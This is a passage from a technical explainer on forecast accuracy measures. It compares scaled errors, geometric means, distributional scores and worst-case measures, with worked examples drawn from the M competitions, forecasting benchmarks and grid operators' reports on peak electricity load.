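The denominator is the average error that a naive forecast would have made on the historical data. The lag $m$ is 1 for a forecast that repeats the last value and 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern. Zeros and repeated values in the data cause no problem unless the naive forecast was right every time, which would make the denominator zero. The analyst can also score a single forecast, whereas a ratio of two methods' average errors needs several forecasts of the same series.

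The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) squares the errors in both the numerator and the denominator, averages each, and takes the square root of the ratio. Suppose a product sold 10, 12, 9, 13 and 10 units in the last five months. The monthly changes were 2, 3, 4 and 3 units, so MASE divides by their mean, 3, and RMSSE divides by their root mean square, 3.08. Two forecasts of the next two months score as follows.

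| Errors in the two months | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units and 3 units | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 unit and 5 units | 1.00 | 1.17 |

MASE scores the forecasts equally, while RMSSE penalises the miss of five units more heavily. Like other squared errors, RMSSE rewards forecasts of the mean, so it is better than MASE for products that rarely sell, but one extreme month can dominate the score.

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports MASE for another reason: it fits the standard tests of equal forecast accuracy, while various other criteria do not.

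A MASE below 1 does not necessarily mean that a method beat the naive forecast over the same horizon, because the divisor measures past errors, usually one month ahead, while the numerator may cover forecasts a year ahead. For a random walk, a series whose monthly changes are independent of one another, the typical naive error grows with the square root of the horizon. The naive forecast's expected MASE at twelve months is then about 3.5, so a method that scores 2 at that horizon is doing well.

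*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) lists good handling of trends among the advantages of MASE. This is true of a steady trend, where changes stay about the same size, but not of exponential growth. If the count that doubles every year from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 has a history of 25, 50 and 100, its past changes average 37.5, and MASE divides by that average. The forecast of yearly tripling has a MASE of 22, and the forecast of growth by 4/3 has a MASE of 7.6. Neither number means much by itself, because the divisor comes from a time when the count was far smaller. The ratio between them is the same as with WAPE, so MASE favours the slower forecast just as strongly.

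### Small divisors

One of Davydenko and Fildes's two objections to MASE is that the naive error in the denominator can be very small. Suppose one product sold 100, 100, 101 and 100 units in four months, and another product's sales changed by 20 units a month on average. A miss of 20 units gives a scaled error of 30 for the steady product and 1 for the other. The average, 15.5, comes almost entirely from the steady product. MAPE has the same weakness when an actual is close to zero.

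Short histories make such accidents more likely. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured this in a simulation that compared TimesFM-3, Google's forecasting model, with older statistical methods. With 24 months of history, a seasonal divisor is calculated from only twelve differences. For one seasonal process, the divisor's standard deviation across simulated series was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for histories of 200 months. For another, it was between 34% and 44% of the mean at every history length. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore regard the levels of MASE in these cases as imprecise and put more trust in comparisons between methods on the same series, where both methods share a divisor.

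Researchers don't agree on what to do when the divisor is missing or zero:

- *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) switches to month-to-month changes (or the equivalent for other data) if the history is no longer than one season.
- *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models* (2026) adds a small constant to every divisor.
- *Hopformer* (2026) treats MASE as undefined and leaves the series out.

If a product sold 5 units every month and the forecast misses by one unit, adding $10^{-8}$ to the zero divisor gives a scaled error of 100 million, while leaving the series out gives it no score. Shchur and colleagues avoided this choice by checking that no task in their benchmark has a divisor close to zero.

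### Relative errors and the geometric mean

The other objection is to how MASE averages across series. Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE is the arithmetic mean of each series' ratio of the method's mean absolute error to the benchmark's, weighted by the number of forecasts in the series. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another with the same number of forecasts, the ratios are 1/2 and 2, so the MASE is 1.25 and the benchmark looks better. They consider this a bias, because halving the error lowers the ratio by 0.5 while doubling it raises the ratio by 1.

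They recommend the geometric mean instead:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$. Ratios of 1/2 and 2 give a result of 1, which means the methods tie. A result of 0.90 means that the method lowers the mean absolute error by 10% on average, where the average is the geometric mean of the ratios.

Whether 1.25 is a bias depends on what the average is meant to measure. If the benchmark misses by 10 units on both series, the method misses by 5 on one and 20 on the other. Its total error is 25 units against the benchmark's 20, so a company that pays a fixed amount per unit of error would pay 25% more. The geometric mean instead measures whether the method tends to improve on the benchmark by a larger factor than it falls short.

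The geometric mean has a clearer advantage when the benchmark could change. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, point out that an arithmetic mean of relative errors can make either of two methods the winner, depending on which one is the benchmark. In the example, each method's average ratio to the other is 1.25, so the benchmark looks better either way. A geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever method is the benchmark.

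The product maker's records show how much the choice of measure can matter. The table covers all the forecasts that the experts changed.

| Measure | Software forecast | After the experts' changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median APE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Absolute error divided by the product's mean demand | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE, relative to the software | 1.00 | 0.90 |

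The experts' changes to the forecasts appear harmful under MAPE but helpful under MASE and AvgRelMAE. Davydenko and Fildes attribute this conflict to the upward changes, which made up 71% of the total. These helped most when demand turned out high and did most damage when it turned out low. APE divides by the actual, so it shrinks the gains and magnifies the damage. Upward changes raised MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5%, left MASE at 0.97 and improved AvgRelMAE by 4%. Downward changes improved AvgRelMAE by 29%. On this evidence, the experts improved accuracy, mostly when they lowered a forecast.

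Dividing by mean demand, as in the third row of the table, is safer than dividing by a naive error because the mean is seldom close to zero, but it assumes that the mean is stable. If a product averaged 100 units in the past and now sells 400, a miss of 40 units counts as 40% instead of 10%.

The geometric mean also has a drawback, since one near-perfect series can outweigh several bad ones. If a method's errors are 0.001, 3 and 3 times the benchmark's on three series, the geometric mean is 0.21. The method appears to cut errors by 79%, although it tripled them on two of the three series. Davydenko and Fildes suggest leaving out the most extreme 5% of values at each end, though doing so barely changed their own result.

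Taking ratios forecast by forecast, instead of series by series, makes these problems worse. When demand comes in small whole numbers, a single forecast is often exactly right, and the geometric mean is then zero or undefined. The geometric mean also favours methods that are usually very close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods with the same average squared error, one of which made more extreme errors. The geometric mean of the ratios was 0.69 in favour of that method.

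If a company insists on percentages, Davydenko and Fildes prefer the geometric mean of the APEs to MAPE, although the geometric mean doesn't work when any error or actual is zero.

### Scores for whole distributions

All the measures so far evaluate a single-number forecast, which leaves out too much when counts are small. For example, two spare parts might each sell 0.2 units a month on average, but one sells a single unit in 20% of months and the other sells ten units in 2% of months. For both parts, a forecast of 0.2 has the lowest expected squared error and a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error, even though a planner would stock them quite differently.

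A forecaster can instead give a probability for each possible count. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares this distribution with the outcome. Write $F(x)$ for the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and $y$ for the actual outcome. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For counts, the integral becomes a sum over 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the forecaster gives a single number with certainty, the score is simply the absolute error.

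For the part that sells one unit in 20% of months, three forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Score if none sells | Score if one sells | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly none | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 20% chance of one | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% chance of one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true distribution gets the best score, and CRPS remains defined however many zeros there are.

Forecasters usually publish a few quantiles instead of the whole distribution, and evaluators approximate CRPS by averaging the quantile loss, as *This Time is Different* (2025) describes. For a forecast $x$ of the quantile at level $q$, the loss in Shchur and colleagues' version is

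$$2\max\{q(y-x),\ (1-q)(x-y)\}$$

At the 90% level, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short. The weighted interval score, which epidemiologists use, is built from the same losses but expresses them in terms of intervals. It combines the scores of several prediction intervals with the absolute error of the median. If the outcome falls inside an 80% interval from 10 to 20, the interval's score is its width, 10. If the outcome is 23, each of the three units outside the interval adds a penalty of 10, so the score is 40.

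These scores can rank methods differently from point measures even when no actual values are close to zero. For the car maker's total sales, Nahrendorf and colleagues found that the best simple statistical method had a lower RMSSE than one of their machine-learning methods (0.640 against 0.750), but the machine-learning method had a lower scaled quantile loss (0.233 against 0.334). A company that needs a safety stock as well as a central estimate would have reason to prefer the machine-learning method.

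Distributional scores also have drawbacks. They require a forecast distribution, which many planning systems don't produce, and a CRPS of 0.16 is hard to explain in a meeting. CRPS is in the units of the data, so large series dominate an average over products unless the analyst scales it. A score built from only a few quantiles can also miss rare events. If a part sells in 5% of months, all nine quantiles from 10% to 90% are zero, so the correct forecast gets the same score as a forecast of zero sales every month.

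### From MAPE to scaled errors in the M competitions

Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the M competitions, a series that tests many forecasting methods on the same data. They changed the error measures as criticism accumulated.

| Competition | Main measures |
|---|---|
| M (1982) | MAPE |
| M3 (2000) | sMAPE, with the median of its individual errors and a median relative error |
| M4 (2018) | sMAPE and MASE combined; a scaled score for intervals |
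| M5 (2020) | RMSSE weighted by sales revenue; a scaled quantile loss |

Makridakis complained that swapping the forecast and the actual changes the APE, and the move to sMAPE followed. sMAPE removed that asymmetry and limited the effect of small actuals, but it introduced another asymmetry, which Goodwin and Lawton showed before the M3 results came out. In 2006, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* rejected every measure used in the first competition and M3. It rejected rankings and the share of cases in which a method beats a benchmark because neither shows the size of the errors.

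M4 kept sMAPE and added MASE. It divided each method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast and averaged the two ratios. This average mixes measures that reward different forecasts, the problem Kolassa raised in his commentary on M4.

M5 used Walmart's daily sales, which contain many zeros. Almost every forecast for a day without sales would have scored 200% on sMAPE, and forecasts of zero for slow products would have scored well on MASE. RMSSE avoids both problems. M5 also weighted the series by revenue. Nahrendorf and colleagues kept RMSSE but dropped those weights because a car maker plans production by volume.

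### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 use

The newest large comparisons test foundation models, which learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further training. The best-known of these benchmarks, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), still used a version of MAPE to score point forecasts. It scored forecast distributions by CRPS, and divided both scores by those of a seasonal naive forecast. It covered 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon.

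In their results, the two measures sometimes differ widely. On data about nature, an automatic version of the theta method, a simple statistical technique, had 5.15 times the MAPE of the seasonal naive forecast but only 1.03 times its CRPS. On data from websites and cloud computing, an early TimesFM model had 2.37 times the seasonal naive forecast's MAPE and 0.98 times its CRPS. Small actual values probably explain much of the difference, though the two measures also evaluate different parts of a forecast.

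GIFT-Eval users have since replaced MAPE with MASE. *This Time is Different* already followed this practice in May 2025, and in August 2025 the GIFT-Eval leaderboard added a ranking by MASE beside its ranking by CRPS. According to *$t_0$* (2026), which calls GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, the calculation now has three steps:

1. Compute the model's MASE, with a divisor from each series' own history.
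2. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios over the 97 combinations.

The second step makes the result easier to interpret than an ordinary MASE, because it compares the model with a naive forecast of the same periods at the same horizon. The model t0-alpha scored 0.724, which means its errors were about 28% lower than the naive forecast's on a geometric average. The third step is close to what Davydenko and Fildes recommended, although MASE still uses an arithmetic mean within each dataset.

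The 100-task fev-bench benchmark uses MASE for point forecasts and the scaled quantile loss (SQL) for distributions. SQL divides the quantile loss by the same historical naive error as MASE. Shchur and colleagues compute a skill score as 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios of a model's error to the seasonal naive forecast's error. For example, if the ratios on two tasks are 0.5 and 0.98, their geometric mean is 0.7 and the skill score is 30%. To keep a single task from dominating, they limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. They also report WAPE in a supplement.

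*Chronos-2* (2026) explains that GIFT-Eval's weighted quantile loss approximates CRPS but depends on the scale of the series, while fev-bench's SQL does not. Large series therefore count for more within a GIFT-Eval dataset, as they do in WAPE. A model that forecasts small series well may look better on fev-bench for this reason alone.

TIME, a 2026 benchmark, also uses MASE and CRPS. *It's TIME* (2026) reports each as a raw value and relative to a naive forecast, along with ranks. *Timestral* (October 2026) compared its models with their rivals on all three benchmarks, and its largest model came first on both measures in each. *Hopformer* still reports MAPE, but only for periods in which the actual value isn't zero.

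### Matching the measure to the data

The best error measure depends on how often zeros occur, whether the series grow, how much they differ in size, and which summary of the outcome the user needs.

| Situation | Suitable measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A few zeros among larger values | WAPE or MASE | Large series dominate WAPE; small divisors distort MASE |
| Mostly zeros, and the user needs the mean | RMSSE | One unusually large order can dominate |
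| Small counts, and the user needs the chance of each outcome | CRPS or scaled quantile loss | The method must produce a distribution |
| Steady trend | MASE or RMSSE | Short histories give unreliable divisors |
| Exponential growth | Log error | Zeros require an added constant |
| Mixed scales, with every series equally important | Geometric mean of relative errors, or MASE | A near-perfect series can dominate the geometric mean |
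| Mixed scales, with every unit or dollar equally important | WAPE | Small series hardly count |
| No small actuals, and the user wants a typical percentage error | Median APE, with a separate measure of large errors | The median alone hides the worst half of the errors |
| The user needs the median | WAPE or MASE | Forecasts of zero can win when sales are rare |

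## Reporting the worst case beside the average

Two forecasters can have the same MAPE even though one is slightly wrong every month and the other is badly wrong once. Suppose each predicts a product's sales for twelve months. If Forecaster A misses by 10% every month, and Forecaster B misses by 5% in eleven months and by 65% in the twelfth, both have a MAPE of 10%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
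|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 10% | 10% |
| Median APE | 10% | 5% |
| Largest APE | 10% | 65% |

If costs rise in proportion to the error, the two forecasters are equally good, but often costs don't rise that way. A shop whose spare stock covers a shortfall of up to 15% would never run out with forecaster A, but would run out once with forecaster B if the bad forecast was too low. A reader couldn't tell the two apart from the MAPE alone, and would choose B from the median error alone. Analysts therefore often publish a measure of the largest errors as well.

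### Maximum APE, and which worst case it describes

The simplest such measure is the maximum APE, the largest absolute percentage error in the evaluated set:

$$\text{Maximum APE} = \max_i \text{APE}_i$$

IBM's manual for the statistics package SPSS calls the largest absolute percentage error MaxAPE and pairs it with MaxAE, the largest absolute error in the units of the data.

When a forecast covers several products and periods, "worst case" can have more than one meaning. The table shows the APEs of twelve forecasts.

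| Product | January | February | March | April | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 15% | 30% | 35% | 20% | 25% |

The largest single error is 60%, for product A in February. The worst period is March, with an average error of 35%. The worst series is product B, with an average error of 30%, although no single error for B exceeds 35%. A firm that forecasts several months ahead also has a worst horizon, the number of months ahead at which its average error is largest.

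A buyer who manages product B needs to know that its forecasts are poor every month. A finance director may care more about March, when the forecasts for all three products were wrong and the losses could add up. Both would misread "worst-case error of 35%" on its own, since the firm also made an error of 60%.

### The SPSS tutorial and errors of fit

IBM's *Examining the model*, a tutorial for a related SPSS product, shows how the maximum error can add information to the average. The software fits models to subscriber numbers in five markets. All the models have a MAPE of about 1%, and most have a maximum APE between 1.8% and 3.7%, but the maximum for the fourth market is close to 7%. A reader who saw only the averages would think the five models fit about equally well throughout.

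The tutorial recommends using the maximum error to imagine a worst-case scenario for the forecasts. But that error comes from the data used to fit the models, where errors are usually smaller than in forecasts. The SPSS manual describes testing the model on a held-back period, which is better because the largest error in that period is at least a real forecast error.

IBM calls the model for the fourth market reliable, even though it has the largest maximum error. Its errors looked random, while those for three of the other markets had a pattern that a better model might have captured. This is reasonable, because even a good model can miss one unusual month badly. IBM's judgement would be easier to check if the tutorial gave the date and cause of the 7% error, which could have come from a price change or a typing mistake.

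### Why the maximum is not a limit

The maximum APE is the largest error so far, and the next one may be larger. Suppose the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Each of the $n$ past cases and $m$ future cases is then equally likely to have the largest error of all (ignoring ties), so the chance that the future cases will break the record is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

After a twelve-month backtest, the chance that at least one of the next twelve months will have a larger error than the backtest's worst month is 12 in 24, or 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. A manager who sets aside just enough money to cover last year's worst error therefore has an even chance of needing more this year, and a higher chance if the market has become less predictable.

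The maximum also tends to grow with the number of cases. Write $F(x)$ for the probability that a single APE is at most $x$. The probability that all $n$ independent APEs are at most $x$ is $F(x)^n$, so the median of the maximum is the value of $x$ for which

$$F(x)^n = \frac{1}{2}$$

If percentage errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, the MAPE is about 8% for any number of cases, but the largest absolute error tends to grow as the number of cases increases.

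| Independent cases | Median of the maximum APE |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 34% |

A forecaster can therefore look worse by making more forecasts. If a better forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 8%, the median worst error in 1,000 cases is 27%, the same as for the first forecaster in 100 cases. A fair comparison of worst errors requires the same cases, or at least the same number of similar ones.

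With normal errors, the worst error grows slowly as cases are added, but percentage errors often have heavier tails, especially when some actual values are small. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^2$, ten times as many cases make the typical maximum about 3.2 times as large, so a worst error of 50% in 100 cases would suggest one of about 160% in 1,000. Correlated errors slow this growth. In a recession, forecasts for 200 products may all be too high in the same month, and those 200 errors then behave like far fewer independent cases.

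### When the worst percentage is a small miss

Maximum APE divides by the actual value, as MAPE does, so it often comes from a small actual value instead of an important error. Of the shop's five products in the first section, product E had the largest APE, although its forecast missed by only 20 units and product C's missed by 80. In the backtest of AI model counts, the worst percentage error came from a single missing model. The SPSS manual notes that the largest percentage error and the largest error in units can occur at different points in a series, with the largest percentage error at the smaller value. Reporting both errors, with the forecast and the actual value for each, lets a reader see whether the worst percentage error matters.

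The maximum can also miss a serious error. An analyst who drops months with no sales from the MAPE also drops them from the maximum. If the shop ordered 500 units for one of those months, that order may have been its most expensive mistake of the year.

Because of the 100% limit on low forecasts, the maximum APE is also more likely to come from a forecast that is too high. Suppose a hospital expects 100 patients in one ward and 1,000 arrive, and expects 25 in another and 10 arrive. The first forecast has an APE of 90% and the second 150%, so the hospital would report 15 surplus beds as its worst case instead of a shortage of 900. Reporting the largest miss in each direction, in beds as well as percentages, would show the shortage too.

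### Percentiles and tolerances

A high percentile of the APEs is steadier than the maximum. The 90th percentile is the error that 90% of cases do not exceed. For the normal errors above, it is about 16%, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards. But the largest errors can get much worse without changing it. If the worst error in 100 cases rises from 30% to 3,000%, the 90th percentile stays the same.

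The analyst can also count how often the error exceeds a tolerance, the largest error the user can absorb. With a tolerance of 20%, forecaster A never exceeds it and forecaster B exceeds it in one month out of twelve. A tolerance is most useful when it comes from the decision the forecast supports, and the analyst should fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone whose worst errors are 19% can choose a tolerance of 20% and report that no error exceeded it.

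In *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning*, Sheehan and Timoshenko (2026) check forecasts against tolerances at the British train operator LNER. They forecast how many passengers will need help at each station, for instance with boarding a train. Each station has its own tolerance for error, in numbers of passengers, based on how flexible its staffing is. For daily totals at London King's Cross, a baseline using the previous year's figures was within the tolerance 58.4% of the time, while their model's forecasts for one or two days ahead were within it 96.3% of the time. The mean absolute error fell from 37.1 to 8.6 requests a day. The percentages are more useful to a station manager, because the remaining 3.7% are days when the staffing plan might not work.

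The same study shows how a tolerance can hide an improvement. At Berwick-upon-Tweed, a small station, the tolerance was so wide that the baseline and the model were both within it 100% of the time, although the model cut the mean absolute error from 4.8 requests a day to 1.4. The count also treats too many staff and too few as equal failures. Sheehan and Timoshenko consider too few staff the greater risk, so they also report a squared error that gives twice the weight to forecasts below the actual value.

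A company with thousands of products can use several tolerances at once. The manufacturer's scorecard in *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* shows what share of spare parts has a MAPE below 10%, from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 40%, and above 40%. It also lists the parts with both high revenue and high error, so planners know where to start. Its main view leaves out extreme outliers and gives the figures for all parts only as brief context. This makes the typical error easier to see but removes many of the worst cases, so the company still needs a list of the largest errors from the unfiltered data.

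### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average error over the worst given share of cases. The measure comes from finance, where it describes the average result of an investment in its worst outcomes. To calculate it for forecasts, sort the $n$ errors from largest to smallest, $e_{(1)} \ge e_{(2)} \ge \dots$, choose a share $\alpha$, and average the first $k$ errors, where $k$ is $\alpha n$ rounded down:

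$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{(j)}$$

Over the worst three of the year's 12 months, forecaster A has an expected shortfall of 10%, and forecaster B has one of 25%, the average of 65%, 5% and 5%. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the average over the worst 10% of cases is about 21% in a large sample.

Unlike a percentile, expected shortfall rises whenever the worst errors get worse. It also doesn't keep growing with the number of cases, as the maximum does. But it needs a reasonably large sample. In ten cases, the worst 10% is a single case, so the expected shortfall is the maximum. One extreme percentage can also dominate it. If one of 100 forecasts has an APE of 5,000% because the actual was close to zero, that forecast adds 500 percentage points to the average of the worst ten.

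### How the worst tenth changed a ranking of 24 methods

In *ModelRadar*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) compared 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from three of the M competitions and a tourism competition. The methods included exponential smoothing and other classical techniques, regression and decision-tree methods, and twelve neural networks. For each series, they held back the last twelve months or four quarters and scored each method's forecasts by sMAPE. They then averaged each method's scores over all series and, to get its expected shortfall, over the 10% of series on which it did worst (about 7,600 series).

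The two averages gave different rankings.

| Method | Rank over all series | Rank over the method's worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| NHITS, a neural network | First | First |
| AutoETS, automatic exponential smoothing | Second | Relatively poor |
| LightGBM, a decision-tree method | Poor | Second |

Most of the 24 methods had average scores between 0.05 and 0.07, so someone reading only the averages would have seen little reason to worry about which to choose. A count of wins, draws and losses helps to explain why exponential smoothing fell behind. Cerqueira and colleagues counted a draw when two methods' sMAPEs on a series differed by less than 10%. By that count, exponential smoothing and NHITS had similar records, with many draws. The researchers conclude that exponential smoothing had a higher average because its worst failures were worse.

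A company that reviews every forecast by hand might accept that, since its planners could catch the failures. A company that orders automatically for thousands of products might prefer LightGBM, which has a worse average but milder failures. NHITS did best on both measures, so a company able to use it would not face this choice. *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024), an earlier study of seven methods and 99,140 series, averaged over the worst 5% of series, and NHITS again came first both overall and in the tail.

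*ModelRadar* scores each method on its own worst 10% of series, so the tail scores of two methods may cover quite different series. To compare methods on the same difficult series, the paper also uses the 10% on which a seasonal naive forecast had the highest sMAPE. Simple exponential smoothing had the best average there, followed by AutoETS and the theta method, but NHITS had the lowest error over its own worst tenth of those series. AutoETS did well on series that were hard for the naive forecast, but it had large errors when its own worst series were chosen separately.

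The series with the worst average errors are not necessarily the ones with the worst single periods. Because the study averages each series before sorting, a series with eleven errors of 5% and one of 65% counts as 10%, just like forecaster B. A separate test covered surprising individual values, defined as those outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% prediction interval. On these values, NHITS did worse than AutoETS, the theta method and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, another neural network. A company that mainly fears a sudden shock would therefore have reason to consider other methods, even though NHITS had the mildest worst-case errors when averaged over whole series.

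Grouping the series in other ways also changed the ranking of the methods. The Temporal Fusion Transformer came second on monthly data, but on quarterly data it came eighth of the ten methods examined in detail. The theta method was best on series with a stable level. Simple exponential smoothing was competitive on non-seasonal series but had the highest error of the ten on seasonal series. An average over all series hides these failures, which a user could avoid by checking the data first.

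The study is a limited guide to worst cases. Because sMAPE has an upper limit, the largest errors look smaller than they would with APE, particularly for methods that forecast far too high. About 95% of the series come from one competition, M4. Each series has only one test period, so a method's failure on it could be bad luck. Cerqueira and colleagues also capped the automatic search for ARIMA models, a family of classical methods, at 20 steps to save time, which may partly explain ARIMA's poor average.

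### Peak electricity load

For electricity grids, forecast errors in a few extreme hours matter more than the average error. An operator must have enough power available in the hour of highest demand, and a good forecast for the middle of the night doesn't make up for a bad one at the peak. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., therefore reports its errors at the daily peak separately from its errors over all hours.

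Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give an average error of 1.63% over all hours of June 2026 and 2.09% at the peaks, for forecasts made at 18:00 the day before. They also list every day on which the peak error exceeded 3%, with an explanation.

| Day in June | Forecast of the peak | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.17% too low | Hotter than expected |
| 3 | 5.46% too low | Hotter than expected |
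| 5 | 3.89% too high | Cooler in several areas |
| 6 | 4.31% too high | Cooler, largely because of thunderstorms |
| 9 | 3.99% too low | Less rain and cloud in the Ohio Valley |
| 10 | 6.00% too low | Early heat, then storms that moved the peak forward |
| 18 | 7.47% too high | Much cooler across the whole region |
| 23 | 3.66% too high | Thunderstorms in the east |

The list is enough to calculate all the measures above. The maximum error was 7.47%. The error exceeded the 3% tolerance on 8 of the 30 days (27%). It was at most 4.31% on 27 days, so the 90th percentile was about 4.31%. The expected shortfall over the worst three days (10%) was 6.3%. If the 2.09% is a simple average of the 30 daily peak errors, the eight listed days account for about 60% of the total error, and the other 22 days averaged 1.1%.

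The list is also the best argument for publishing individual worst cases, despite the weaknesses of the maximum. Smith and Kimmel blame the weather for all eight errors, which suggests that PJM would gain more from better weather forecasts than from a better model of how people use electricity. A 90th percentile would not show this. Publishing the date of an error also lets outsiders check the explanation against weather records. The evidence would be stronger if PJM also gave the weather forecast errors for its good days, since the temperature forecast may have been just as far off on some days when the load forecast was accurate.

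The direction of an error also matters. The largest error, on 18 June, was a forecast that was too high, which can lead an operator to pay for power stations that it doesn't need. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the largest of those errors was 6.00%, on 10 June. A daily figure can also hide a larger error at the peak. On 2 June, PJM's error was 0.41% over all hours but 3.17% at the peak.

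Monthly averages don't reliably show which months had serious errors. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page reports that PJM overestimated demand by a relatively large margin during a major winter storm in late January 2026. Yet PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) for that month gives an average peak error of 1.87%, lower than in June. For July, PJM (2026) reported an average of 1.77%, though forecasts on three days were too high by more than the 3% tolerance.

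The neighbouring operator in New England reports the error on the worst day of each month beside the MAPE. In one ISO-NE (2025) table covering January to October 2025, September had a MAPE of 1.46%, the third lowest of the ten months and well within the goal of 2%. It also had the worst day of the period, with an error of 6.81%. July had the highest MAPE, 2.24%, but its worst day had an error of 5.70%. Someone comparing the months by MAPE alone would therefore have missed the largest daily error.

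A small forecast error can matter when there is little spare capacity. *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) describes a case in New England on 11 June 2026. At about 8 a.m., the operator expected a peak of 21,500 megawatts and a surplus of 65 megawatts, so demand only 0.3% higher would have used up the surplus. Before noon, several power stations failed and the operator raised its forecast to 22,150 megawatts because of hotter, more humid weather. It started two more generators, declared an alert and cut some electricity trades with neighbouring areas. The actual peak was 21,145 megawatts, so the morning forecast was 1.7% too high and the later one 4.8% too high. These errors would hardly affect a yearly MAPE, but the extra 650 megawatts in the second forecast contributed to the decision to start more generators.

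An operator can also report its average error over a set of difficult days. George's report for February 2026 gives an average peak error of 1.40% for nine consecutive very cold days, when demand reached at least 18,900 megawatts each day. This is better evidence of forecast accuracy in extreme cold than a yearly average. But choosing days by their actual demand tends to make even a good forecaster's predictions look too low, as with the supermarket data. Choosing them by forecast demand or forecast temperature avoids this.

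Past errors can't cover conditions that haven't occurred yet, so operators also simulate them. For the winter of 2025–26, ISO-NE simulated 20 extreme weather events 720 times each, varying fuel stocks, imports and power station failures. In the worst of these 14,400 cases, the region fell short by about 168,000 megawatt-hours over 21 days, or 2% of its demand. Like the largest error in a backtest, this figure is a maximum, and more runs could have produced a larger one. But the simulations also include combinations of cold weather, low fuel stocks and failed power stations that New England has not yet experienced.

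## Breaking error down by horizon

Forecasts usually become less accurate as the horizon grows, so a MAPE that pools several horizons can hide poor long-range forecasts. Reporting a separate MAPE for each horizon avoids this, but the long-horizon values come from fewer cases, and those cases often overlap.

### Why error grows with the horizon

For a random walk, the naive forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, a rule that came up earlier with MASE. This is because the error at $h$ months is the sum of $h$ independent monthly changes, whose variances add up. If one change has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error at $h$ months has a standard deviation of

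$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

Many series return to a normal level instead of wandering. If a share $\phi$ of any deviation survives from one month to the next, old surprises fade, and the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{1+\phi^2+\phi^4+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}}$$

The table shows the approximate MAPE in both cases if the typical monthly surprise is 4% of sales and $\phi$ is 0.8.

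| Horizon | Random walk | Return to a normal level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 months | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 6 months | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| 12 months | 13.9% | 6.7% |

In the second case, a forecast for next year is barely worse than one for six months ahead, because at both horizons the forecaster knows little beyond the normal level. A wrong growth rate compounds every period, so it can make errors rise faster than in either column. But noise in small counts adds about the same amount of error at every horizon.

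For any type of series, a forecaster who uses new data well should do at least as well on average at shorter horizons, because they could always reuse an earlier forecast. Someone forecasting December's sales at the end of November, for example, could reuse the forecast they made in June. Patton and Timmermann (2012) showed that the expected squared error of the best possible forecasts never falls as the horizon lengthens. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) extends the result to quantile forecasts, including the median. Both results assume that the series behaves stably over time. If published errors fall at longer horizons, the method may be wasting recent information, or the analyst may have tested the horizons on different periods.

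### How the mix of horizons changes the average

Suppose two firms forecast sales one month and six months ahead, but in different proportions.

| | One month ahead | Six months ahead | Pooled MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10% (90 forecasts) | 30% (10 forecasts) | 12% |
| Firm B | 9% (50 forecasts) | 28% (50 forecasts) | 18.5% |

Firm B is more accurate at both horizons, yet its pooled MAPE is about 50% higher than firm A's. The same thing can happen within one firm over time. If firm A's planners started making more six-month forecasts, their pooled MAPE would rise even if no forecast got worse.

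Giving each horizon equal weight puts the firms in the right order, with 20% for A and 18.5% for B. But firm A's six-month figure comes from only ten forecasts, and equal weighting gives those ten as much influence as the other 90. It also assumes that both horizons matter equally to the user.

### One origin or many

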